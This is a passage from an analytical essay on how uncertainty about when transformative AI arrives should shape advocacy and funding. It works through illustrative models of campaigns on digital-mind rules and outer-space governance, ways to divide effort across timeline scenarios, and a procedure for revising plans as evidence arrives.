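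Because the formula multiplies its inputs, halving any row halves the total. This table changes one row at a time:

| Change | Early | Middle | Late | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.64 |
| Adoption 20%, 40% and 60% | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Digital minds matter 40% in every scenario | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Persistence 30% in every scenario | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Any of these changes puts the campaign last among the four actions. A fall of just 7% in the total would be enough.

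The chance of adoption also explains why the campaign scores higher in the late scenario than in the early one. If that chance were the same in every scenario, the campaign would score a third higher in the early scenario than in the late one. An advocate with a quick route to a decision, such as a contact at an AI company, may therefore do more good if AI arrives early.

The formula also overstates the campaign's value, because it counts every adopted rule, including those that would have passed without the campaign. If the campaign raises the chance of adoption by five percentage points in each scenario, its total value falls to about 0.2. A good rule would have to be worth about 170 instead of 10 to bring the total back to 3.64. Someone who expects trillions of digital minds may find that value reasonable, but the ranking would then depend almost entirely on how much those minds matter.

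Finally, the formula assumes that the rule does good. Even a 4% chance that it does an equal amount of harm instead would lower the total to about 3.35 and put the campaign last. The content of the rule therefore matters as much as its chance of passing. A review clause in a law against AI personhood would be a safer goal than a broad grant of rights. It should also be easier to win, because legislators could accept it and still keep the ban for now.

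## Worked case: shaping the rules for outer space

Rules for outer space, like rules for digital minds, do good only if they are still in force when they are needed. In the earlier comparison of four actions, space rules ranked first on Toby Ord's forecast, which puts most of its probability on the late scenario, and last on Daniel Kokotajlo's. That ranking depends on the assumption that space rules are worth more if AI advances slowly, but some people who have studied the question believe the opposite.

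### What is at stake

The most crowded part of space is low-Earth orbit, which held about 10,000 working satellites in mid-2025, according to *Space governance*, a guide Fin Moorhouse wrote for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Armed forces use some satellites to detect missile launches, so a country that lost them in a crisis might not know whether it was under attack.

Further out, asteroids hold large amounts of raw material, and the Sun gives off more than a billion times the energy that reaches Earth. A country or company that captured even a small part of this energy could outgrow its rivals without going to war. It might do so with a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Jordan Stone, who researches space governance, cites a 2013 estimate that building one would take about 36 years. He thinks advanced robots could build one much faster, but calls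 this his subjective opinion.

Almost all the resources people could ever use lie beyond the solar system. Moorhouse's guide describes probes that could copy themselves and settle a large part of the reachable universe after a short burst of launches. Whoever launched them might determine the values and institutions of those settlements for a very long time. According to *How to Make the Future Better*, whoever grabs such resources first will, by default, keep them.

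### The rules today

The basic law is the Outer Space Treaty, which entered into force in October 1967. UNOOSA, the UN's space office, lists among the treaty's main principles that all countries may explore and use space, and should do so for everyone's benefit. Article II, which the FAA, the American launch regulator, publishes in full, bars countries from acquiring any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, "or by any other means". The treaty also bars them from putting nuclear weapons in orbit or building military bases on the Moon, according to Defense Daily.

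The treaty leaves it unclear whether a company that mines an asteroid owns what it extracts. The Moon Agreement of 1979 set demanding rules on natural resources, but the biggest space powers did not join. In 2015, the United States recognised the property rights of its citizens and companies in space resources, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have also passed laws to attract space mining companies. A UN working group is discussing the subject, but 80,000 Hours describes it as slow.

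In October 2020, the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, ten principles for exploring the Moon and other celestial bodies. The principles cover the use of space resources and ways to keep missions from interfering with each other. According to *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026), they are non-binding and apply only to governments' civil activities, which leaves out companies and armed forces. Some critics fear that the safety zones countries set up around their landing sites will effectively become national territory. China and Russia are organising a rival lunar programme with its own rules.

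### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Accords have spread quickly. Fifty-two countries had signed by the start of President Trump's second term in January 2025, and Vietnam has since become the 78th signatory. More signatures may strengthen the principles as a norm, but they do not make the principles binding or more detailed.

In October 2026, the Chinese government described space law as "increasingly lagging behind" and said it wanted the UN to remain the main place for making rules (Global Times, *China's Position on Strengthening Outer Space Governance*, 2026). It supports an arms control treaty and opposes exclusive arrangements, but does not propose a rule on who owns mined material.

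The rival blocs can still agree on a rule when all of them would lose without one. In November 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, passed its first top-level resolution on lunar exploration. Global Times' *ITU adopts first-ever resolution on spectrum use for lunar exploration* (2026) reports that China, Russia and Brazil submitted it jointly. The detailed work takes longer, however. According to IT-Online's *ITU sets sights on the Moon* (2026), an ITU conference asked for studies of new lunar frequencies in 2023, and countries will consider them at the next conference in 2027.

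Work on safety in orbit is also slow. WAM's *UAE reaffirms commitment to international cooperation, space sustainability at UN* (2026) describes a UN expert group with a mandate from 2025 to 2028. The group is drafting two recommendations, one on round-the-clock contacts for satellite operators and one on sharing data to prevent collisions. In arms control, 38 countries have promised not to carry out missile tests that destroy satellites, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space*.

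NASA wants a base on the Moon by 2032. The Romanian news report *NASA a prezentat contracte de 10 miliarde de dolari pentru viitoarea bază* (2026) says that eight companies will compete for up to $10 billion of lunar delivery contracts over ten years. Akin (2026), a law firm, reports that the FAA has proposed changes to its launch and re-entry rules. None of these developments settles who may own space resources on a large scale, so they offer little help to someone campaigning for a rule on ownership.

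### Space rules as a bet on fast progress

Settling space widely would take an enormous amount of engineering, which people probably cannot do this century without advanced AI. Moorhouse agrees that space is likely to matter greatly this century only if transformative AI arrives. On this view, the value of work on space rules depends largely on fast AI progress. If transformative AI arrives early, a rule also has less time to lose its force before it is needed.

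In a discussion of Moorhouse's guide, a critic accepted that space matters mainly if AI arrives, but argued that space, like everything else except alignment, can wait. On this view, superintelligence would erase the effects of most rules made now, whether its goals were right or wrong. The critic gave the example of a Mars settlement that would take 80 years to become self-sustaining without advanced AI. If superintelligence arrived after 60 years, it might make all that work obsolete within another five.

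Moorhouse largely agreed. He said that solving AI alignment comes first, and that he is much less enthusiastic about long-term space rules than about alignment or AI governance. But he thought some work on those rules might still matter after transformative AI arrived. For example, if people concluded beforehand that they should not rush to settle space, that conclusion would have some chance of affecting what happened afterwards. He argued that anyone certain that nothing would survive should be equally sceptical of other efforts to improve institutions or values. He also pointed out that the objection does not apply to near-term work such as preventing an arms race in space.

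The critic then distinguished between working out what to do and getting people to care about doing it. A superintelligence might work out the fairest way to divide the asteroids, but people may still need to prepare for the second task, for instance by making sure that those who build AI care about everyone else. This narrows the disagreement. Detailed plans for allocating resources will probably become obsolete, but an agreement that no country may take those resources alone could still affect who decides.

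### Why slow progress may matter more

Stone argues that work on space governance matters more now if an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in AI capabilities driven by AI research) comes closer to 2060 than to 2030. By then, a few countries or companies may control the best asteroids, the lunar poles and much of the world's launch capacity, and military systems in space may be well established. When AI speeds up technological progress, those with a head start could use their existing mines and factories to build much larger ones and keep everyone else out.

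He thinks AI would not automatically undo these advantages. Rival countries might each control advanced AI, one group might have AI that serves only its interests, or leaders might ignore good advice. In any of these cases, technology could advance quickly without government improving. People would then manage expansion with the institutions that exist when AI arrives.

A critic replied that if AI makes existing advantages permanent in space, it will do the same on Earth, where it could entrench dictatorships and military power. The critic concluded that it would be better to work on AI directly than to try to fix every other problem before AI arrives. This is a good reason to rank AI governance above space governance, but not to expect space rules to fail. Most space resources also have no owner yet, so a rule about them need not take anything from anyone, as redistributing wealth on Earth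 would.

Stone's argument depends more on whether a large space industry will exist before advanced AI. 80,000 Hours says that launch costs have fallen from roughly $50,000 to less than $1,500 per kilogram over four decades, and that SpaceX is aiming for about $10. But even at $200 per kilogram, launching an ordinary 20-kilogram solar panel would cost $4,000, many times the panel's price. If space industry consists mainly of satellites and a few Moon bases when AI arrives, the head start that worries Stone will be small.

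Stone also doubts that space would determine which country becomes dominant. He currently guesses that growth on Earth could give one country an overwhelming lead before it needed resources from space. That country might then ignore any space rule it disliked. But he remains open to the possibility that a weaker country could overtake the leader by building a Dyson swarm first.

### Rules that expire and rules with a trigger

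*How to Make the Future Better* recommends keeping options open, because nobody knows how people should divide up space. MacAskill would like to delay large-scale mining and settlement, and to make early rules temporary, as with AI rights. He cites Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founding members signed interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones after five years. The permanent agreements came into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

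A similar process that began in 2027 would produce a permanent agreement in 2036, at the end of the middle scenario. In the early scenario, countries would have only the interim terms, so those terms should already restrict large-scale claims.

MacAskill also suggests "if-then" agreements, which countries sign now but take effect only under stated conditions. For example, a limit on claiming space resources could begin once an intelligence explosion is under way, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the Earth's. Until then, companies could carry on as before, which should reduce their opposition.

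A trigger makes a rule's value depend less on the forecast. Suppose countries could agree on a limit that applies only from 2029 to 2036. It is worth 10 in the middle scenario, where transformative AI arrives in those years and expansion begins soon afterwards, and nothing otherwise. A limit with a trigger is worth 7 in every scenario, less than 10 because countries might dispute whether the condition has been met. The dated limit has an expected value of 4.8 on Kokotajlo's forecast of March 2026, 3.5 on Ord's and 3.3 in the test case. It is the better choice only for someone who gives the middle scenario a probability above 70%.

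A trigger does not help if countries fail to agree in time. If the chance of agreement before expansion begins is 25% in the early scenario, 80% in the middle one and 90% in the late one, the limit with a trigger is worth 5.6 on Ord's forecast and 3.8 in the test case. So the forecast still matters when deciding whether to start the campaign, but no longer when choosing the dates in the agreement.

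The condition also has to be clear. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could not say precisely how much AI progress had sped up, so governments could argue for a long time about whether an intelligence explosion had begun. The size of the space economy is easier to measure, but only after countries agree on what to count. 80,000 Hours values the private space industry at just over $300 billion, or roughly 0.3% of a world economy of about $120 trillion. If satellite services on Earth count towards the 1%, ordinary commercial growth might eventually reach the threshold. If only mining and manufacturing in space count, the industry is very far from 1%.

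A threshold of 1% may also leave little time. If the space economy doubled every year from there while the Earth's stayed the same size, it would become the larger of the two in just under seven years. If it doubled every six months, it would take a little over three years, about as long as the UN expert group has for its two recommendations. Countries therefore need to agree on the limits in advance, rather than just promise to negotiate once the threshold is reached.

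MacAskill proposes adding a short clause to new space laws or treaties that would allow missions beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or if inspectors had verified that their purpose was scientific. He thinks this might meet little resistance, and Moorhouse's guide suggests this could be because governments care little about gains they may not survive to enjoy. The same indifference could make them careless about enforcing the clause. The clause might also fail because the country best placed to launch such a mission would have the most to gain from breaking the agreement.

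### How the scores of 1, 3 and 5 depend on persistence

In the earlier comparison, the value of shaping space rules in each scenario comes from

Value = chance of large-scale expansion × chance of adoption in time × persistence × 10

Persistence and the factor of 10 have the same meaning as for digital minds, and all the inputs are again invented.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of large-scale expansion | 80% | 75% | 70% |
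| Chance of adoption in time | 25% | 80% | 90% |
| Persistence | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Value, rounded | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The chance of expansion is lowest in the late scenario because AI may never become transformative. Adoption is unlikely in the early scenario because international rules take years to negotiate. Persistence is high in the late scenario because, by Stone's reasoning, many companies and governments will have reasons to defend a rule if they have built mines and bases under it for decades.

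This table changes one row at a time:

| Change | Early | Middle | Late | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Persistence 10% in every scenario | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Persistence 80%, 50% and 20% | 1.6 | 3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Expansion 30% in the late scenario | 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Adoption 5%, 20% and 40% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

A persistence of 10% represents the critic's suspicion that AI will erase the effect of most rules. Space rules then come last by a wide margin, at about a sixth of their original value. A good rule would have to be worth about 64 instead of 10 to make up for this. Someone who thinks the rules could affect almost all the resources people will ever use may accept that figure, but the ranking would then depend mainly on a guess about the very distant future.

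The persistence figures of 80%, 50% and 20% represent the view that rules wear out with time, and they reverse the effect of the forecast. With the original figures, moving from Ord's forecast to Kokotajlo's lowers the value of space rules by a quarter, from 3.9 to 2.9. With the new figures, the same move raises it by about 15%, from 1.9 to 2.2. A planner who says space rules are worth more if AI is slow, or if it is fast, is therefore mostly making a claim about how long rules last. Someone who finds both views equally convincing can average the scores, which gives 1.3, 3 and about 3.2 for the early, middle and late scenarios, so it hardly matters whether AI arrives in the middle or late one.

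The adoption figures are probably too high for a binding treaty. The major powers rejected the Moon Agreement, and even the ITU is taking four years to consider new lunar frequencies. An 80% chance of adoption is easier to believe for a clause in a national law or another non-binding principle, but governments can drop these more easily, so persistence would be lower.

As with digital minds, the formula also counts rules that would have passed without the campaign. If the campaign instead raises the chance of adoption by five percentage points in every scenario, its value falls to about 0.23, slightly more than the 0.21 for the digital minds campaign on the same assumption. Nobody can estimate either campaign's value precisely enough for this difference to matter. However, one person may have more effect in the smaller field. 80,000 Hours estimates that 400 to 500 people work directly on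 space governance, while Stone estimates that its long-term questions get the equivalent of about three full-time workers.

The formula leaves out benefits that come before large-scale expansion. Fewer collisions in orbit and a lower risk of attacks on early-warning satellites would help whether AI arrived in 2028 or 2060. An advocate who expects AI to erase the effects of most long-term rules could work on these problems instead, and try to add a trigger or a clause on distant missions when governments next revise their space laws.

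## Spreading effort across scenarios and revising the plan

One person should usually put all their effort into the action they rank highest. A large foundation, or everyone working on AI risk as a group, should support several actions and adjust the mix as forecasts change.

### Who should hedge

Hedging means spreading effort so that some of it helps whenever transformative AI arrives. This makes a very bad result less likely, but it does not raise the average. On the equal mix of Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts, the campaign for digital minds is worth 3.64 and the campaign for space rules 3.41. Splitting time equally between them achieves about 3.53 on average, less than working only on digital minds.

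Investors have good reason to spread their savings, because an extra dollar matters less to them the richer they are. That reason hardly applies to a small donor to a large cause, as the AI shares example showed. Splitting a working week between two fields is usually even harder to justify, because it takes time to become good at either.

A large funder is in a different position because its own spending uses up the best opportunities. Its first million dollars might pay for the most promising projects in a field, and its tenth million for projects it would once have rejected. At some point, the next million does more good elsewhere, even if that means preparing for a scenario the funder considers less likely.

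### Dividing a large budget

The simplest rule assumes, as Cotton-Barratt did, that each doubling of the work on a scenario does the same amount of good. The total value is then

Value = sum of (probability × leverage × logarithm of the effort on that scenario)

Leverage here is the good that each doubling does if the scenario comes true. An extra unit of effort is worth probability × leverage ÷ the effort already there. If that figure is higher in one scenario than in another, moving effort to the first raises the total. The best division is therefore the one where an extra unit is worth the same everywhere, which happens when

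Share of effort = probability × leverage ÷ sum of (probability × leverage) over all scenarios

The table gives the resulting shares for the early, middle and late scenarios, first with equal leverage and then with the multipliers from Levin's post (3, 1 and 1/3).

| Forecast | Equal leverage | With Levin's multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | 28 / 48 / 24% | 60 / 34 / 6% |
| Ord, March 2026 | 10 / 35 / 55% | 36 / 42 / 22% |
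| Equal mix | 19 / 41.5 / 39.5% | 51 / 37 / 12% |
| Test case, November 2026 | 50 / 33 / 17% | 80 / 17 / 3% |

If leverage is equal across scenarios, each scenario's share of effort equals its probability. These shares cover all the work that anyone does before transformative AI arrives. People can still work on the late scenario after 2028, so this year's work should lean further towards the early one. Levin's multipliers already include some of that lean, because the multiplier of 3 partly reflects how few people are doing early work. Someone who starts from 51/37/12 should not lean further for that reason.

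Nobody knows which column is right, but a compromise limits the loss from choosing wrongly. If a field follows one column for the equal mix and the other turns out to be correct, the mistake is equivalent to losing 27 or 28% of its budget. If it goes halfway between the two, at about 35/39/26, the equivalent loss is less than 8% whichever is correct.

The best split of effort also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the good done rises with the square root of effort, returns diminish more slowly, and each scenario's share should be proportional to (probability × leverage)². With the equal mix and Levin's multipliers, the early scenario then gets about 63% of the effort and the late one 3%. If returns did not diminish, all effort should go to the scenario with the highest probability × leverage.

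#### Filling the gaps

The rule applies to the whole field, so a single funder has to consider what others are already doing. Suppose others have put 60 units of effort into the early scenario, 30 into the middle one and 10 into the late one, and leverage is equal across all three. On the equal mix, an extra unit is worth 19/60 = 0.32 in the early scenario, 41.5/30 = 1.38 in the middle one and 39.5/10 = 3.95 in the late one.

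A donor with one unit should give it all to the late scenario, even though the field needs to cover all three. A foundation with 20 units should give about 19 to the late scenario and one to the middle. With Levin's multipliers, the small donor should instead choose the middle scenario, but only by 1.38 to 1.32.

The same rule can divide a budget between actions if each action's score represents the good done by each doubling of spending on it. Among the four actions compared earlier, the pace-insensitive one gets between 24 and 29% of the money and the space rules get between 20 and 27%, depending on the forecast. No action's share changes by more than eight percentage points across the forecasts, although three of the actions rank first on at least one. A large funder can therefore keep a fairly steady portfolio, while individuals with different forecasts make quite different choices.

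### Specialists in a field that covers every scenario

Toby Ord thinks individuals should specialise, as long as the field as a whole prepares for every plausible AGI arrival date. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he uses the analogy of a town beside a volcano. The volcano might erupt within a year, so the town needs an evacuation plan. It might also not erupt for ten years, which would leave time to build earthworks to divert the lava. The town should do both, but different people can work on each.

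Cotton-Barratt likewise suggested separate efforts for early and late AI instead of a single strategy for both. He added that an unusually good opportunity in one scenario is often better than a typical opportunity in the other. Someone with such an opportunity should therefore probably take it, even if it belongs to the scenario that already gets more attention.

#### Regret is a poor guide

Ord thinks many people avoid long projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI arrived just before they finished. He expects he would feel this way too if transformative AI arrived while his publisher was typesetting his next book. But feeling foolish would not show that starting the book was a mistake, because he has to decide before he knows when AI will arrive.

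Fear of regret can also deter people from preparing for AI to arrive early. Cotton-Barratt noted in 2015 that people who prepare for an unlikely early arrival will probably look as if they wasted their time, and he thought this might discourage such work more than it discouraged work on distant AI. This may be less of a concern now that many more people expect AI soon.

The minimax regret rule from decision theory selects the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Of the four actions, this is digital minds, which could fall short by at most 2, compared with 2.6 for the pace-insensitive action and 3 each for the company and the space rules.

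However, the rule ignores probabilities. Following it would still mean choosing digital minds if the early scenario were 99% likely, even though that choice would then be worth about 2, compared with 3.4 for the pace-insensitive action. Someone who wants to do the most good should therefore accept a fair chance of regret.

#### Whether most people should work on early scenarios

In a reply that Rob Wiblin reads out in the interview, Ryan Greenblatt agrees with much of Ord's argument but thinks most people should focus on short timelines. He thinks early scenarios offer more leverage, for the reasons covered earlier. He also considers them fairly likely, and puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research within five years at 50%. Finally, he expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI takes longer.

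Ord accepts nearly all of this but says it doesn't apply to everyone. Someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035 may do best to keep working towards it. He gives the same advice to Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher seeking a fundamentally different way to make AI safe, with stronger guarantees. If, eight years from now, governments become willing to delay superintelligence, they may need such an alternative to be ready.

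Some long projects also have nobody working on them. Wiblin says he knows of no organisation figuring out what to do when there is no work left for humans. Building one might take three years, so if everyone planned for 2028, nobody would start.

The allocation rule can be used to calculate how much leverage is needed to justify Greenblatt's advice. On the equal mix, with the late scenario's multiplier kept at one third, the early scenario should get more than half of the effort only if work on it has at least 2.9 times as much leverage as work on the middle scenario. Levin's figure of 3 is just above that threshold. In the test case, the early scenario gets more than half even if its leverage is slightly lower than the middle scenario's.

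Greenblatt is therefore probably right about the field if the newest forecasts are right. On the equal mix, the answer depends on a multiplier that Levin calls crude. Neither result settles what a particular person should do. Ord guesses that about half of the plans that pay off in the 2030s, and would be best if nobody had to worry about AI arriving first, should give way to quicker ones.

### How effort is divided now

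Nobody seems to have published a count of how much money or working time goes to each scenario, which makes the gaps hard to find. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging against early AI and are now betting on it, but he isn't sure because the full range of work is hard to know. He is more confident that governments and the rest of society give too little attention to early AI.

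The closest thing to data is a 2023 survey by Justen, Base and Li, who asked AI safety experts whether the field should sprint or pace itself. About eight favoured pacing because they expected leverage to stay high for five to ten years. Four or five thought the next one or two years were especially important, and about five thought the next few months were especially important for policy work.

Supporters of a sprint cited short timelines, the British government's AI summit and the coming American election. The others expected a slow takeoff and later chances to influence policy, and some thought the field was too immature to use resources well.

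The survey records opinions about what people should do, not what they were doing. Only 19 of the 54 invited experts responded, and the organisers had chosen people they knew. The answers are also three years old, and some of the events that made 2023 seem urgent are long past.

For each grant, a funder can write down when the work should take effect and roughly how useful it would be in each scenario, then ask a few other large funders for the same information. Adding up the answers, even roughly, would show whether, say, 5% or 50% of their combined money helps only if AI arrives before 2029.

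### What a better forecast is worth

If the best plan depends on the forecast, a better forecast is valuable because it lets people change their plans. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates that value using a spending model Cook had built with Corlouer. It compares two forecasts of when AGI will arrive, a short one with a median of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039, which Cook took from Metaculus.

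Cook considers a funder who is nearly certain of one forecast, has chosen the best spending plan for it, and then becomes convinced of the other forecast. He calculates how much better the new best plan does than the old one, judging both by the new forecast. In his summary, switching plans raises utility by about 40% for a funder who moves from medium to short timelines, and by about 20% for one who moves the other way. Utility is again the discounted chance that AGI goes well, so a 40% gain would raise a 10% chance to 14%.

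It is less clear which direction brings the larger gain. In his discussion of the results, Cook writes that people who are wrongly confident of short timelines gain the most, which conflicts with his summary. He also used his own guesses for the inputs, was less confident in these results than in his earlier ones, and expected smaller gains from a version that allows for more uncertainty. The errors Trammell found in the underlying model are another reason not to rely on the exact figures.

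Small changes in timeline estimates hardly matter for planning. Cook found little or no gain when the probability of short timelines changed by less than 10%. Moving from 40% to 60% also made little difference to the best spending plan. Better forecasts help most when people are very confident and wrong, and least when the problem is easy, because AGI then goes well under almost any spending plan.

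The value of knowing when AGI will arrive also depends on how much that knowledge would change the best plan. In Dickens's model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate stays low even if AGI is near. A funder who accepts this model therefore has less to gain from knowing the arrival date than one who accepts Cook and Corlouer's model.

For the four actions, a realistic forecast is worth much less than a perfect one. Someone using the equal mix chooses digital minds, which has an expected impact of 3.64. If they knew in advance which scenario would come true, they could choose the best action for it, and their expected impact would be 5.11, a gain of 40%. (The match with Cook's figure is a coincidence.) If they learned only that the test case is a better forecast than the equal mix, they would switch from digital minds, now worth 3.16,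 to the pace-insensitive action, worth 3.40, and gain about 8%.

### Moving from early plans to late ones

Uncertainty about the pace of AI progress gives people some reason to prepare for early scenarios first. If they prepare for AI in 2028 and turn out to be wrong, they can move on to later scenarios in 2029, but if they prepare for 2040 and learn in 2028 that AI is months away, they may have no time to do anything useful. Starting with early scenarios therefore has more of what economists call option value, the value of being able to change plans later.

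Early work may also better prepare people for what comes next. Cook points out that many urgent projects build skills that people can use later, partly because few people have practised working under time pressure.

The exception is work that has to build slowly. Suppose a treaty campaign needs eight years and starts at the beginning of 2027. On the equal mix, it has about a 50% chance of finishing, at the end of 2034, before transformative AI arrives. If the campaigners spend two years on early scenarios first, that chance falls to about 40%, which reduces the campaign's expected value by a fifth. Similarly, a movement that grows by 25% a year and starts two years late will be 36% smaller at any later date than if it had started on time.

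The option-value argument therefore works best for people whose later plans can wait. It works badly for someone already partway up a career ladder, who may have to start again from the bottom after leaving. Cotton-Barratt also warned that if work on early-AI scenarios becomes too prominent and AI does not arrive early, people may stop listening to warnings about later AI. He thought it should be possible to guard against this. One way, presumably, is to say openly that early arrival is a risk and not a prediction.

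### A procedure for revising the plan

A planner can prepare for new evidence by deciding in advance what would change the plan. This takes four steps.

1. **Find the break-even probability.** The campaign for digital minds ranks first on the equal mix, which gives the early scenario 19%. The pace-insensitive action overtakes it when the early scenario reaches 31%, if the middle and late scenarios keep their relative sizes, or at the 40% found earlier if they split two to one.

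2. **Name the observations that would cross it.** One might be an AI company reaching the automated coder milestone by the end of 2027. A binding agreement to slow AI down would be evidence in the other direction.

3. **Set review dates.** Twice a year is probably enough, with an extra review if one of the named observations occurs. One date should be the start of 2029. If transformative AI has not arrived by then, the equal mix becomes 51% for the middle scenario and 49% for the late one. The planner should also estimate each action's value again, because a project that has not started will have two years less to finish.

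4. **Keep some effort on actions that are useful at any pace.** This step is for funders and organisations, since a small actor should still back the best action. Support for government testing of AI is one example, and if-then agreements are another, because their conditions adjust to the pace.

The second step requires an estimate of how strong the evidence would be. Suppose there is a 70% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027 if transformative AI arrives before 2029, and a 20% chance if it does not. These figures are invented. If the milestone happens, then

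New probability of the early scenario = (0.19 × 0.7) ÷ (0.19 × 0.7 + 0.81 × 0.2) = 45%

That is above both break-even figures, so the planner should switch. If the milestone does not happen, the same method gives 8%, and the plan stays as it is.

The planner's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by the chance of each outcome. Here, the milestone has a 29.5% chance of happening, and the weighted average of 45% if it happens and 8% if it doesn't is 19%, the probability the planner started with. A planner who expects next year's evidence to make early AI seem more likely should therefore raise the probability today.

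#### Why not to switch after every model release

A single new model is usually weak evidence. A forecast of steady progress already assumes a stream of better models, so only a surprising one should change it much. If a release is 1.2 times as likely when AI is coming before 2029 as when it isn't, it raises the probability of the early scenario from 19% to 22%, still well below both break-even figures. Several surprises in the same direction can add up, so the planner should record each one and consider them together at the next review. Ord similarly recommends spending less time on daily AI news, because who is ahead this month will matter little if AI takes another decade.

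METR's October 2026 report was surprising enough to justify an extra review of the probabilities, but that review need not lead to a new plan.

Changing plans also takes time. In the test case, moving from digital minds to the pace-insensitive action raises a person's yearly impact by about 8%. If they lose three months of work to the move, they need about three and a half years to make up the loss. On the same forecast, there is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives within a little over two years, so they would do better to stay with digital minds. But a funder deciding on its next grant loses almost nothing by switching.
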